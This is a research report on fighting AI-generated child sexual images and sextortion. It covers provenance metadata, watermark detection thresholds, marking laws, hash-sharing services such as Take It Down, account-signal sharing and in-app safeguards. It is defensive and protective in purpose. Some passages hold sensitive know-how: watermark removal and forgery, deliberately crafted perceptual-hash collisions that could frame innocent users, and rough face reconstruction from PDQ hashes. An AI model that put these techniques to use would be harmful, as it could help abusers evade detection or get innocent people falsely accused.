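The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the European Commission, explains how it works. The image generator computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the picture changes. It adds a statement, such as the model's name and the time, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the provider's public key can check that the provider made this statement about this exact picture.

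Such a signature is practically impossible to forge but easy to lose. Cropping or recompressing the picture can break the signature, and many platforms strip metadata from uploads to save space or protect privacy. Fritz notes that a C2PA block often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the picture itself. A screenshot is a new file, so it doesn't carry the original's metadata.

The signature also proves only who made the statement, not that it is true. C2PA doesn't require anyone to verify what a signer writes, and it accepts signatures made with expired or revoked certificates. Police can reasonably trust a statement signed by a known AI company, but they have much less reason to trust the same statement from an unknown signer.

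### Hidden watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the pixels too faint for people to see. A secret key determines the pattern, and a detector with the key can look for it later. Google's watermark, SynthID, uses a separate program to mark the finished picture. *SynthID-Image* (2025) explains that this method lets SynthID work with any image model. A research method called Stable Signature instead adjusts the part of the generator that produces the final pixels, so that every picture it makes carries the mark.

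Someone running an open-weight model at home can leave out a separate watermarking program, just as they can leave out a separate filter. A watermark built into the model comes with the download, although the user may be able to remove it by training the model further.

Detectors have to allow for damage to the mark. Suppose a watermark consists of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1. In an unmarked image, each bit that the detector reads has a 50% chance of matching, so about 24 will match by luck. The provider therefore picks a threshold that luck will rarely reach. The chance that at least 41 bits match is

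Σₖ₌₄₁⁴⁸ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

or about 3 unmarked images in 10 million. C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match.

A lower threshold finds more damaged marks but causes more false alarms. The table compares two thresholds, assuming that damage gives the detector a 10% or 20% chance of misreading each bit of a mark, independently of the other bits. These error rates are invented for illustration.

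| Bits that must match | False alarms in 10 million unmarked images | Marked images found, 10% of bits misread | Marked images found, 20% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 41 | 3 | 90% | 23% |
| At least 36 | About 3,600 | 99.9% | 85% |

The right threshold depends on how the mark is used. A platform that only adds a small "AI-generated" notice could accept the lower one. A hotline that uses marks to decide which children to look for first should choose the higher one, because a false alarm could lead it to treat a photograph of real abuse as generated.

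Tracing an image to a user's account is harder. Fritz explains that a watermark can carry a user identifier, but each additional identifier adds another chance of a false match. If a provider gave each of a million users a different 48-bit mark and kept the threshold at 41, an unmarked image would have about a 27% chance of matching some user's mark. The provider would need a longer mark or a stricter threshold before it could accuse anyone.

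### How well marks survive

The best recent evidence on whether watermarks survive AI editing covers watermarks from academic research. In *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight of them with five AI editors, making ordinary changes such as swapping an object or changing the style. After one edit, the detectors still found seven of the watermarks in at least 98.6% of images, but found the eighth in only 63% to 80%, depending on the editor.

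The methods differed more after further everyday changes, such as recompression or blurring. On average, detectors still found four of the watermarks in at least 99% of images, three others in 80% to 97%, and the weakest in fewer than half. The weakest method's detection rate fell from 98% to 6% after five successive edits, while five others stayed at 100%.

These rates are probably too optimistic for police work. Lee and Cho set their thresholds to allow about 1% false alarms. For a 256-bit watermark, they required only 147 matching bits. At a 1% false alarm rate, a hotline checking a million photographs of real abuse would wrongly label about 10,000 of them as generated. With the 41-of-48 rule, it would probably mislabel none, but a stricter threshold would also miss more damaged marks.

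The test also didn't include SynthID, and nobody in it tried to remove a watermark. Fritz doubts that any watermark can withstand every determined attempt at removal and concludes that no marking technique is a complete solution. Mai and colleagues describe the research as mixed on how reliably a watermark built into a model survives further training.

Marking an image with both metadata and a watermark makes it less likely that all the information will be lost. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT and its other image tools. The metadata can carry more detail, while the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

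Even so, a missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a school thinks there is a 50% chance that a nude of a pupil is fake, and that one in five such fakes carries a mark the school can detect. Finding no mark lowers the chance of a fake only to 44% (0.4 / 0.9). The one-in-five figure is again invented, but the true figure for sextortion could easily be lower. A school that treated a missing mark as proof that a picture is real would wrongly disbelieve many children who said theirs was fake.

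Investigators can also use a classifier trained to recognize generated images even when they carry no mark. Fritz warns that these classifiers often do well in controlled tests but perform worse on altered pictures or images from new generators. They can also mistake real photographs for generated ones, so they are useful for deciding which images a person should examine, but not for closing a case.

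### What police can learn from a mark

When police receive an abuse image of a child they don't recognize, they need to know whether someone is abusing that child now. A reliable sign that the whole image is synthetic could let them search first for the children in other images. NCMEC considers labels on AI images critical to how police sort and investigate reports.

However, a mark usually shows that an AI tool processed the picture, not that the tool invented everything in it. Many of NCMEC's AI-related reports concern people who applied AI to existing CSAM. If the tools marked their output, those files would carry an AI mark even though they show real victims. Fritz also describes forgery, in which someone makes an image look watermarked when the official system never marked it. So an AI mark alone is not a good reason for police to stop looking for a child.

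Police should respond to a sextortion case just as quickly when the image is marked as AI-generated, because the immediate danger comes from the threat, whether or not the image is real.

Marks are more useful for finding the offender. If a watermark shows that a fake came from a hosted service, police can ask the company for records of who made it. If the watermark belongs to an open-weight model, it may identify the model but not the person who ran it. The watermark can still help once police have seized a device. Mai and colleagues explain that, together with other evidence, a watermarked image can help investigators tell whether someone generated the image or only downloaded it. The law often treats these acts as separate offenses.

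Checking for marks is still cumbersome. IPTC, the press standards body responsible for widely used photo metadata, says researchers and fact checkers have to upload an image by hand to each AI provider's system. OpenAI's checking tool recognizes only marks from OpenAI's products. Uploading suspected CSAM to one company after another would also be legally risky, since AI companies can lawfully handle it only in narrow circumstances. Hotlines and police would need detectors they can run on their own computers, or a secure service built for this purpose.

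### The gap in labeling

From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. The companies that sent the reports flagged just over 11,000, or about one for every 14. The report form had an option to flag AI-generated files for most of that period, so the lack of one explains little of the gap.

Some companies may not have used the option. Others probably couldn't tell whether an image was AI-generated, because the platform that finds an image is often not the company whose tool made it. Marks could help with the second problem. A platform could automatically check each image for a mark before reporting it, fill in the AI field, and record which service the mark points to. This would save NCMEC's staff some work and help police contact the right company.

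OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes one step in this direction. In July 2026, the company began letting other organizations build its checks into their own systems. But these checks find only OpenAI's marks, and NCMEC would still have to examine unmarked images itself. NCMEC doesn't say how many of its 158,000 files carried a mark, so it isn't clear how much of the gap automatic checks could close.

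A mark also shouldn't affect whether a platform acts on a victim's report. A generated nude can still be CSAM or NCII, though a moderator who sees the mark might treat it as less serious. The mark is useful for sending the report to the right team and for the later investigation.

### Whether a label reduces the harm

A label could help a child convince a parent or teacher that a picture is fake, and it would be better evidence than the child's denial. The child may have even better evidence in the ordinary photograph used to make the fake. An adult who compares the two can recognize the same face and background without any watermark.

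Labels may help less with classmates, whose reaction may not depend on whether they believe the picture is real. In *Deepfake Privacy*, Kugler and Pace (2021) asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos. Labeling a video as fictional made people consider it less wrong, except when it was pornographic. This suggests that a label can correct a false impression but doesn't address the violation of privacy.

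The study measured what adults thought of the video's maker, not how they would treat the person shown, so it is only indirect evidence about what would happen in a school. Still, it fits PsyPost's account of research by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, which reports that sexual deepfakes can damage a person's reputation, relationships and mental health even when viewers know they are fake. A label also seems unlikely to deter someone who shares a fake as a joke, since they may already know it is fake and expect their friends to know too.

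Eaton et al. (2025) showed AI-generated nudes to 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia, and asked about the harm to the people depicted. Participants thought female victims suffered more than male ones. The study didn't test labels, but if parents and teachers share this view, some may tell a boy that the picture is "only a fake" when he needs help with the threat.

No study seems to have tested whether labels make teenagers less willing to share a fake sexual image of a classmate. Researchers could test this without showing anyone a sexual image by describing a situation to students, telling only some of them that the picture is labeled as AI, and asking what they would do and what they would think of the person in it. They should ask separately whether students would believe the picture is real and whether they would share it, because a label could reduce belief without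 reducing sharing.

### The duty to mark

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The Act exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the original, but turning a clothed photograph into a nude is very unlikely to qualify.

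The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers whose systems were already on the market until December 2 to comply. It is therefore too early to judge how well authorities will enforce the duty against older systems.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark generated images as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A nudify operator with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000 for failing to mark its images, though a separate EU ban on nudification systems carries larger fines.

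Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, which about 190 organizations had signed by the end of July. *Transparency of AI generated content*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, says the code generally requires several layers of marking, including signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single technique is enough. Providers that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

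California passed a similar law, the AI Transparency Act, in 2024 and later delayed its start to August 2026. As passed, it covers generators that are accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It requires them to put a hidden disclosure in their images and offer a free tool for detecting it. The busiest nudify sites have enough visitors to fall under this law, but smaller services don't.

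Both laws are most likely to affect companies that want to operate legally. OpenAI, for example, extended its marking to text in the EU in October 2026 to comply with the AI Act. Those companies' image tools are also the most likely to block requests to undress a child. Anonymous nudify operators who already ignore the law against making such images have little reason to obey a law about labeling them, especially since a mark could lead police to their customers.

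## Can hash sharing stop an image nobody has seen before?

Hash sharing cannot stop a new image by itself. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and companies share lists of hashes so they can recognize copies of an image without sharing the image itself. Someone has to find or submit the image before its hash can be listed. A fake that a blackmailer made an hour ago won't be on any list, but the child he is threatening can sometimes add its hash to one before he publishes the image.

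### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact hash identifies one particular file. As the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. An exact hash therefore almost never matches the wrong picture by accident, but it misses any copy that an app has recompressed. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a slightly changed copy gets a similar hash. According to *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), NCMEC uses the exact hashes MD5 and SHA-1 and Microsoft's perceptual hash PhotoDNA.

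PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, works as follows, according to software documentation on pkg.go.dev:

1. The program shrinks the picture and converts it to shades of gray.
2. It smooths the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 × 64 brightness values.
3. It rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and keeps the strengths of 16 × 16 coarse ones.
4. It compares each of these 256 strengths with their median, and writes 1 if the strength is higher and 0 if it isn't.

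The result is 256 bits, which fit into 64 characters, as *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019) notes. To compare two pictures, a platform counts the bits that differ between their hashes. PDQ's documentation recommends treating 31 or fewer differences as a match. A recompressed copy might differ from the original in 10 bits, which counts as a match. An unrelated picture differs in about 128, because each bit has a 50% chance of agreeing.

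Real photographs behave much like this. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, compared 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photos. The pairs differed by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. They also altered 250,000 of the photos. Recompressed copies differed from their originals by about 2 bits on average, and enlarged copies by about 6.

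If the bits of unrelated pictures were independent coin tosses, the chance of 31 or fewer differences would be

Σₖ₌₀³¹ C(256, k) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 10⁻³⁷.

The true risk is much larger because some different pictures look alike. The closest of the random pairs differed by only 10 bits, which would almost never happen if each bit were a coin toss. That pair was probably two shots of the same scene.

PDQ's more common error is missing a copy. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, altered images in many ways and searched for the originals in a list of about 99,000. PDQ recognized nearly all the compressed and rescaled copies, but only 49.5% of all the altered ones. The researchers set the threshold to allow about one false match in 10 million comparisons. The best method they tested found 75.5%. Some of the alterations were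 drastic, so these figures don't show how many copies platforms miss in practice.

### Each new fake needs its own hash

Hash lists work best for images that circulate for years. NCMEC has received images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years, and only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025 were unique. Once analysts have reviewed an image, software can recognize later copies. This also works for generated images that circulate, and the IWF adds realistic ones to its list.

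A sextortion image is usually new, and the blackmailer usually keeps it private. If he does post a fake on three sites, one hash can help all three find it. But he can make another fake of the same child within minutes. If he starts from a different photograph, the new hash will differ from the old one by about 128 bits, so the earlier submission won't help. A second fake from the same photograph would keep the face and background, so it might be close enough to match, though nobody seems to have tested this.

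Children can't solve the problem by hashing all their ordinary photographs in advance. Even if the hash of a clothed photograph matched a fake made from it, it would also match the innocent original wherever the child or a friend had posted it.

### How a child uses Take It Down

NCMEC launched its free Take It Down service in December 2022 with initial funding from Meta. Suppose a blackmailer sends a 15-year-old a fake nude of the boy. The boy opens the site, confirms that the picture shows him under 18, and selects the file on his phone. His browser computes the picture's hash. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues inspected the site's code and found that it uses the PDQ hashing algorithm (*Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, 2024).

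According to NCMEC's *Take It Down*, the picture stays on the victim's phone and only its hash goes to NCMEC, which adds it to a list for participating platforms. The victim doesn't have to give a name. Platforms can compare the hash with pictures on their public or unencrypted services, remove any match and, where appropriate, report it to the CyberTipline. Submitting the hash before the blackmailer posts anything helps, because some platforms have only a limited ability to search older posts.

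The boy doesn't have to prove the picture is fake, since NCMEC accepts both real and generated images. But the service's front page describes images "taken" before the user turned 18, so a child with a fake could easily think the service isn't for him. NCMEC could fix this by adding a sentence about fakes there.

NCMEC also warns users not to share the picture on social media after submitting it, because a match could get their own account blocked. The hash identifies the picture but not the reason for sending it, so the software could flag a boy who forwards the fake to a friend for advice just as it would flag the blackmailer.

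### When the child has no copy

Take It Down can't create a hash without the file. If the blackmailer only describes the fake, the child has nothing to submit. The child also has nothing to submit if the blackmailer secretly recorded a video call or showed the picture in a message that has since disappeared.

Even a child who can see the fake in a chat may not know how to submit it. NCMEC tells users not to download an image in order to submit it, and to use the device on which the image was originally taken. That works for a boy who photographed himself but makes little sense for a fake, which the blackmailer made on a device the child has never seen. The rule presumably exists to prevent more copies of illegal images. NCMEC should say what a child may do with a fake that a messaging app has already saved on their phone.

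Without a file, the child can still report the threat and the blackmailer's account to the CyberTipline. If the picture appears later, NCMEC can ask the platform to remove it, but this is weaker protection because someone has to find the picture first. Blackmailers often have to show a fake to make the threat believable, so many victims will have seen one. There don't seem to be any figures on how many have a file they could submit.

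The blackmailer may also publish a different image from the one he sent. IWF analysts regularly see collages that combine a nude, the boy's face, his contact list and text accusing him of being a rapist or a pedophile. A collage has its own hash, so a child who has both the collage and the original picture should submit both.

### StopNCII and Report Remove

StopNCII, run by the British online-safety charity SWGfL, works much the same way for adults. The user's device creates the hash, and SWGfL never receives the image. The choice of service depends on the person's age in the picture, not their age now. An 18-year-old threatened with a picture of himself at 17 should use Take It Down, and one threatened with a picture from last week may need StopNCII.

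Report Remove, the British service run by the IWF and Childline, works differently because an analyst looks at the image. The child creates a Childline account and uploads the image or gives its web address. If the analyst judges the image illegal, the IWF hashes it and shares the hash with its member companies. According to the IWF's *Report Remove*, Childline suggests that the child check the account for updates a few days later and offers counseling in the meantime.

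| Service | Who can use it | Who creates the hash | Published scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down | Anyone shown under 18, in any country | The user's device | More than 130,000 submissions in 2025, covering more than 273,000 images and videos |
| StopNCII | Adults, for images of them at 18 or older | The user's device | 2 million images and more than 785,000 cases in its first four years |
| Report Remove | Under-18s in the UK | The IWF, after an analyst has seen the image | 1,894 reports in 2025; 2,963 images and 509 videos confirmed as illegal |

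The StopNCII figures come from SWGfL's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). They are totals since 2021, so they aren't comparable with the annual figures for the other two.

Report Remove gives platforms a hash they can trust more, and the child hears back. But the child has to let a stranger see the picture, which some frightened teenagers won't do. Sextortion victims do still use it. Of the 1,175 reports the IWF acted on in 2025, 394 contained signs of sextortion, and the true number may be higher because the IWF relies mainly on what the child mentions. A British teenager under threat could reasonably use both Report Remove and Take It Down, since each list may go to different companies.

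### How much it stops

Children are using Take It Down much more than they used to. It received 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes in 2023, according to Hawkes and colleagues. Submissions have nearly tripled in two years, and hashes have tripled.

These numbers measure demand, and none of the three services seems to publish how often a submitted hash matches an attempted upload. NCMEC can't tell an anonymous user whether a platform found the picture. When SWGfL says StopNCII protects 2 million images, it means that their hashes are on the list, not that platforms have blocked 2 million uploads. Most blackmailers don't carry out the threat, so most hashes from sextortion cases may never match anything, even if the service works.

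The closest figure on removal concerns the notices that NCMEC sends after it learns where an image is. It sent more than 172,000 in 2025, and the average image or video came down after 2.6 days, though it isn't clear how that average treats notices that didn't lead to removal. A whole school could see a picture in that time. A hash that blocks the upload would work much faster, which is the main reason to submit one early.

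The other large uncertainty is how widely companies use the shared lists. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing its main list of more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies are registered to send NCMEC reports, and just over 300 did so in 2025. The share of users covered is probably far higher than 78 out of 2,000 suggests, since five companies filed over three quarters of the reports and the largest platforms are the most likely to use the list. The IWF's list held 3.2 million hashes and 54 members subscribed to it, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*.

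Take It Down's hashes go to a separate group of platforms. An Indiana government page, *Take It Down Initiative*, names Facebook, Instagram, OnlyFans, Yubo and the pornography company MindGeek as the participants at launch, and TikTok had joined by the time Hawkes and colleagues wrote. StopNCII's 17 partner services include those of Meta, TikTok, Snap, Reddit and X, but not Telegram or Discord. Platforms join these programs voluntarily, and a blackmailer can post on a site that belongs to none of them.

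He can also send the picture straight to the child's friends, as blackmailers usually threaten to do. A hash list on a company's servers can't help if the messages are end-to-end encrypted. NCMEC reports that many offenders now move conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly, which probably makes this gap more important. INHOPE's *What is Report Remove?* adds that the IWF can't remove pictures stored on other people's devices or behind a paywall.

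Platforms could publish three numbers without identifying anyone: how many Take It Down hashes matched at least one upload, how many of those uploads they blocked before anyone saw them, and how many matches were wrong. Readers could then judge whether the service mainly prevents publication or mainly reassures children. Reassurance matters a great deal to a child who might otherwise pay or hurt himself, but it should rest on accurate information about what the service can do.

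### Sharing information about accounts

A blackmailer with many victims may have a different image of each one, but he is unlikely to use a separate identity for each. Lantern, a program run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, lets companies share signals about accounts that have broken their child safety rules, such as email addresses and usernames.

Suppose one platform closes an account for sextortion and shares its email address. Another platform can check whether any of its own accounts use that address, and investigate before the blackmailer contacts more children. This suits financial sextortion because the offender often meets the child on one app and makes the threat on another. It works equally well whether the image is real, fake, or a bluff and doesn't exist.

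A signal doesn't prove that an account's owner did anything wrong, because someone may have hacked the account or two people may share an address. If every company automatically closed accounts when a signal arrived, one mistake could remove an innocent person from several services. Each company should therefore look for evidence on its own platform before acting. Offenders can also open new accounts with new details, so Lantern probably works best against those who reuse the same details.

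The Tech Coalition has wide industry support. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists board members from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Roblox, Snap and TikTok, among others. A seat on the board doesn't show whether a company shares signals through Lantern, or how quickly. The most useful evidence would be the number of sextortion accounts that companies closed because of a signal, and how many they later restored.

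### Classifiers for images on no list

Some platforms also use classifiers that try to recognize CSAM nobody has hashed. Because developers generally can't train a model on CSAM, they may have to combine classifiers trained legally on separate traits, such as sexual activity and age, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* explains. If both classifiers give an image a high score, a moderator examines it. Once the moderator confirms that it is CSAM, platforms can use its hash to detect later copies.

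Classification is the only one of these methods that could catch a fake that no one has submitted. There seem to be no independent published error rates for complete CSAM classifiers. The nearest evidence is for one component, which detects whether a picture contains a child. The best detector that Creţu and colleagues tested on captioned pictures caught 94% of the pictures that contained a child, but only 35% of the pictures it flagged contained one.

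That result also depends on how common children were in the test. The published rates imply that about one picture in six contained a child. If only one picture in 1,000 contained a child and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 370 would be correct. This detector was meant for cleaning training data, where wrongly discarding a picture does little harm. A moderation tool could use a stricter threshold to wrongly flag fewer pictures, but it would then miss more children.

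Older teenagers are again the hardest case, and a human reviewer may not be able to tell a boy of 16 from a man of 19 by appearance either. But a reviewer can also read the threat, look at the profile and consider the age the victim gives. A victim's report makes classification much easier because it gives the platform a reason to examine a particular picture instead of searching billions of innocent ones.

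Review is also necessary because a wrong flag can make someone lose an account that holds years of family photographs, or start a criminal investigation. As with refusals in image generators, weak evidence can be enough to hold back a picture but not to report someone.

### False matches and misuse of the lists

Hash matching makes far fewer mistakes than a classifier, but the number of mistakes grows with the length of the list. If a list has N hashes and each comparison has a probability p of a false match, an innocent upload produces Np false matches on average. With 12.1 million hashes and the benchmark's rate of one in 10 million, that is 1.2 per upload, which would make the list useless. At one in a billion, roughly one innocent upload in 80 would still match a hash on the list.

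Real systems presumably produce far fewer false matches, or platforms would have stopped using them. The benchmark used a product catalog full of near-identical pictures, which caused most of its false matches, and it was too small to measure a rate of one in a billion. But platforms don't publish their own rates, and a list of nude images may contain many similar poses, which could also cause false matches. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends human verification when a perceptual match has serious consequences.

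Researchers have shown that people can also create false matches deliberately, by constructing a harmless picture whose PDQ or PhotoDNA hash matches another image's. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* warns that a leaked hash list could help someone frame an innocent user. The main protection is again human review, since a reviewer would see at once that the picture isn't CSAM. Companies that suspend accounts before any review leave users exposed to this attack.

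Nobody at NCMEC sees the pictures behind the hashes submitted to Take It Down, so a malicious user could submit the hash of an ordinary photograph to get it removed. For the main list, NCMEC's analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash. Platforms should therefore treat a Take It Down match as a request to check the picture, not as a finding that it is CSAM.

A hash can also reveal something about the picture. Hawkes and colleagues trained an image generator on 1,000 photographs of celebrities and used it to reconstruct faces from their PDQ hashes. Some of the reconstructions had the right hair color and face shape. NCMEC says on its website that nobody can recreate an image from its hash. The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice in 2023 about this claim and had received no reply when they published.

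The claim is too strong, but the reconstructions were rough. On average, their PDQ hashes matched those of the originals in 54.8% of bits, barely above the 50% expected for unrelated pictures. The best reached 69.5%, while a PDQ match requires about 88%. A better generator might produce closer reconstructions, but an attacker would first need to obtain the hashes. Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit an image only if it is already online or they have serious reason to expect that it soon will be. A child facing a threat to publish meets that condition, so the risk of reconstruction is not a good reason to avoid the service.

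The researchers also propose a technical remedy, private set intersection, which compares two lists and reveals only the entries that appear in both. A platform would then learn a child's hash only if it already had a matching picture. Existing methods are slow when one side has billions of images, and in 2024 the researchers were still planning a version suited to this use.

Even with encryption, NCMEC couldn't update old Take It Down submissions to a better hash, because it never had the pictures. Children would have to submit new hashes, and some will have deleted the pictures.

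Outsiders can do little to check the lists, because the images are illegal to view and publishing the hashes would make misuse easier. An authorized auditor can still check a sample. NCMEC commissioned the company Concentrix to audit its main list, and reported that 99.99% of the files reviewed were CSAM. If that rate held for all 12.1 million hashes, about 1,200 would be wrong. This kind of audit doesn't measure how accurately platforms match images to the list. It also can't cover Take It Down, which stores no pictures to inspect. The best available check on that service would be for platforms to publish how many matches their reviewers rejected.

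## What can interrupt a threat while it is under way?

A hash list can block an image when someone tries to publish it, but a blackmailer who wants money makes his demand before publishing anything. Nearly half of the Australian victims received the threat less than a day after first contact, so an app, a payment company or a parent may have only a few hours to step in. Most safeguards that act in those hours work against fakes as well as real pictures, because they target the stranger's account, his messages or the payment. The main exception is the warning an app shows before a child sends a nude, which never appears if the child sends nothing.

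### Keeping strangers from reaching the child

An app can block messages to a minor from people the minor doesn't follow or know. Instagram also makes teenagers' accounts private by default, which hides most of the photos a blackmailer could turn into a fake. But the profile picture usually stays visible, and Canada's tipline has found that offenders often use only that picture.

A threat to send a picture to a child's friends is more frightening if the blackmailer can name them, so Instagram hides follower lists from accounts it suspects of sextortion. This may matter even more when the image is fake, because a blackmailer who makes the threat without first talking to the child can't have learned who the friends are from conversation.

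The company has to recognize sextortion accounts before it can hide the lists from them. It can recognize some without reading messages, for example by noticing that a new account is contacting many teenagers with whom it shares no friends. On December 4, Meta (2026) announced that it had worked with law enforcement to remove over 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. The accounts had suspected links to sextortion rings in West Africa, according to an AFP story published by CP24, *Meta removes 1.8 million ‘sextortion’ accounts from Nigeria, Ivory Coast* (2026).

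That is about 20,000 accounts a day, whereas NCMEC received 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025. Some of the accounts presumably targeted adults, and some may never have reached anyone. One person can also open many accounts, so the total doesn't show how many blackmailers Meta stopped, or for how long. It would be more useful to know how many minors a typical account had messaged before Meta removed it.

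Safety features also don't always work as companies promise. Duffy (2026), in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, reported on tests of these features in June. That overall share is a reason not to trust a company's list of features, but it is weak evidence about sextortion in particular, because a broken limit on messages from strangers, unlike a broken screen-time reminder, could expose a child to blackmail.

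### Warnings that teenagers click past

Some apps deliver a stranger's message but add a warning. The best data on these warnings come from *Periodic notice Report 3*, which eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, published in July 2026. eSafety required seven companies to explain what they did about child sexual exploitation, including sextortion, in the second half of 2025.

Snapchat warns users aged 13 to 17 about messages from anyone who shares no friends with them, has been blocked or reported by others, or is in a region where their friends aren't usually located. Of the Australian teenagers who received a warning, 99.64% clicked through to the message and 0.30% clicked the option to report or block the sender.

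The warning did not necessarily fail for the other 9,970, since many of the senders were probably harmless and a teenager who reads a message but never answers has also avoided the danger. Snap could measure the effect by comparing how often teenagers with and without a warning replied to accounts it later banned. Still, a limit that holds the message back is likely to protect more children than a warning that nearly everyone dismisses.

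Discord shows teenagers a similar alert, designed with Thorn, when an unfamiliar user messages them. Like most of these safeguards, it works only if the company knows the user's age, so a 14-year-old who signed up as an adult won't get it.

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required some platforms, including Instagram, Facebook and Snapchat, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. A working age limit could prevent many cases, since 57.7% of the victims in the Australian survey first experienced sextortion before turning 16, according to eSafety. But the rule doesn't cover Discord, iMessage or WhatsApp, and it leaves out 16- and 17-year-olds. It took effect only three weeks before the companies' reporting period ended, so their answers can't show whether it works.

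### Nudity checks on the phone

Apple's Communication Safety feature uses the phone itself to check pictures and videos for nudity. It blurs any nudity it finds in iMessage or FaceTime video messages and gives the child a way to tell a trusted adult. In iMessage, the child can also report the picture to Apple. The feature is on by default for users under 18 if the phone has their correct age.

Other apps use similar checks to warn a child who is about to send a nude. The warning could give a hesitant child time to reconsider, and it works in encrypted chats because the phone does the checking. But it can't stop a blackmailer from making a fake elsewhere. It might still help if he uses the fake to demand real pictures, though a child under threat is more likely to ignore the warning.

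A nudity check can also flag a fake nude when it arrives. That gives the child a chance to report it, but the child can still read the threat sent with the image. The check can't flag a message that says only "I have your picture."

### When there is no way to report the threat

In iMessage, a child could report a picture to Apple but could not report a threat if nobody had sent a nude in the app. eSafety points out that this excludes victims whose blackmailer is bluffing and victims who sent the picture on another service. It also excludes a child whose blackmailer only describes a fake. Children who had sent a real nude in iMessage might have to report their own picture, which could easily deter them from reporting.

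Other services had different gaps. WhatsApp had a report button but no category for sextortion or child abuse. Discord offered no way to report from within a voice or video call. Google Messages used a long web form, and Google received no reports of child sexual exploitation through it worldwide during the six months.

If a company reports no cases, a bad reporting form is a much more likely explanation than an absence of abuse. Thorn notes that Instagram files a clear majority of the reports of apparent sextortion. Some of the difference between companies must come from how hard they look and how easily users can report, so parents can't infer from a low count that an app is safe.

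Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 victims of NCII for *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* and found the process of reporting it to platforms hostile, opaque and ineffective, with forms that forced complicated harms into narrow categories. Thirteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but the iMessage design is a clear example of the narrow categories.

A simple remedy would be a "someone is threatening me" option that requires no image and is available in every chat and call. The company could then examine the sender's account and show the child where to get help.

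| Safeguard | If the child sent a real nude | If the image is fake and the child sent nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on messages from strangers | Can prevent contact | Can prevent contact |
| Private account | Makes the child harder to find | Also hides most photographs he could use, but usually not the profile picture |
| Hidden follower lists | Make the threat less specific | Make the threat less specific |
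| Detection of suspicious accounts | Can end the contact | Can end the contact, but there may be fewer messages to judge by |
| Warning before sending a nude | Can prevent the picture | No help, unless he goes on to demand a real one |
| Blurring of nudes that arrive | Little help | Can flag the fake |
| Report button | Helps | Helps if the child can report a threat without an image |
| Payment controls | Can stop the transfer | Can stop the transfer |

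### What companies look for in messages

Financial blackmailers reuse sentences, so software can estimate how likely a message is to be part of a sextortion script and pass it to a human reviewer. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, says her investigators keep seeing the same scripts and images in different cases. The table shows how far companies used this kind of language analysis on private messages in late 2025. The encryption details come partly from Newswav's *Instagram is dropping end-to-end encrypted chats. This is what is changing*.

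| Service | Language analysis for sextortion in private messages | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| iMessage | None | By default |
| Google Messages | None | By default |
| WhatsApp | Only on messages users reported | By default |
| Facebook Messenger | Only on messages users reported | By default |
| Instagram | Only on messages users reported | Optional until May 2026 |
| Snapchat | Only on messages users reported | Photos and videos, but not text |
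| Discord | None | In some parts |
| Microsoft Teams | None | Not by default |

Encryption explains the lack of checking only in the first half of the table. On the last four services, the company could read at least some messages but checked them for sextortion only when a user complained. Meta had begun using large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's direct messages without waiting for a report, and has since started extending this to sextortion.

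Discord tried language analysis but dropped it because the results weren't accurate enough. Imperfect software could still flag messages for a reviewer or show the child a notice. A more lasting problem is that blackmailers can now use a chatbot to reword their scripts. Threats from a former partner are also harder to detect, because they follow no script.

### From a public app to a private chat

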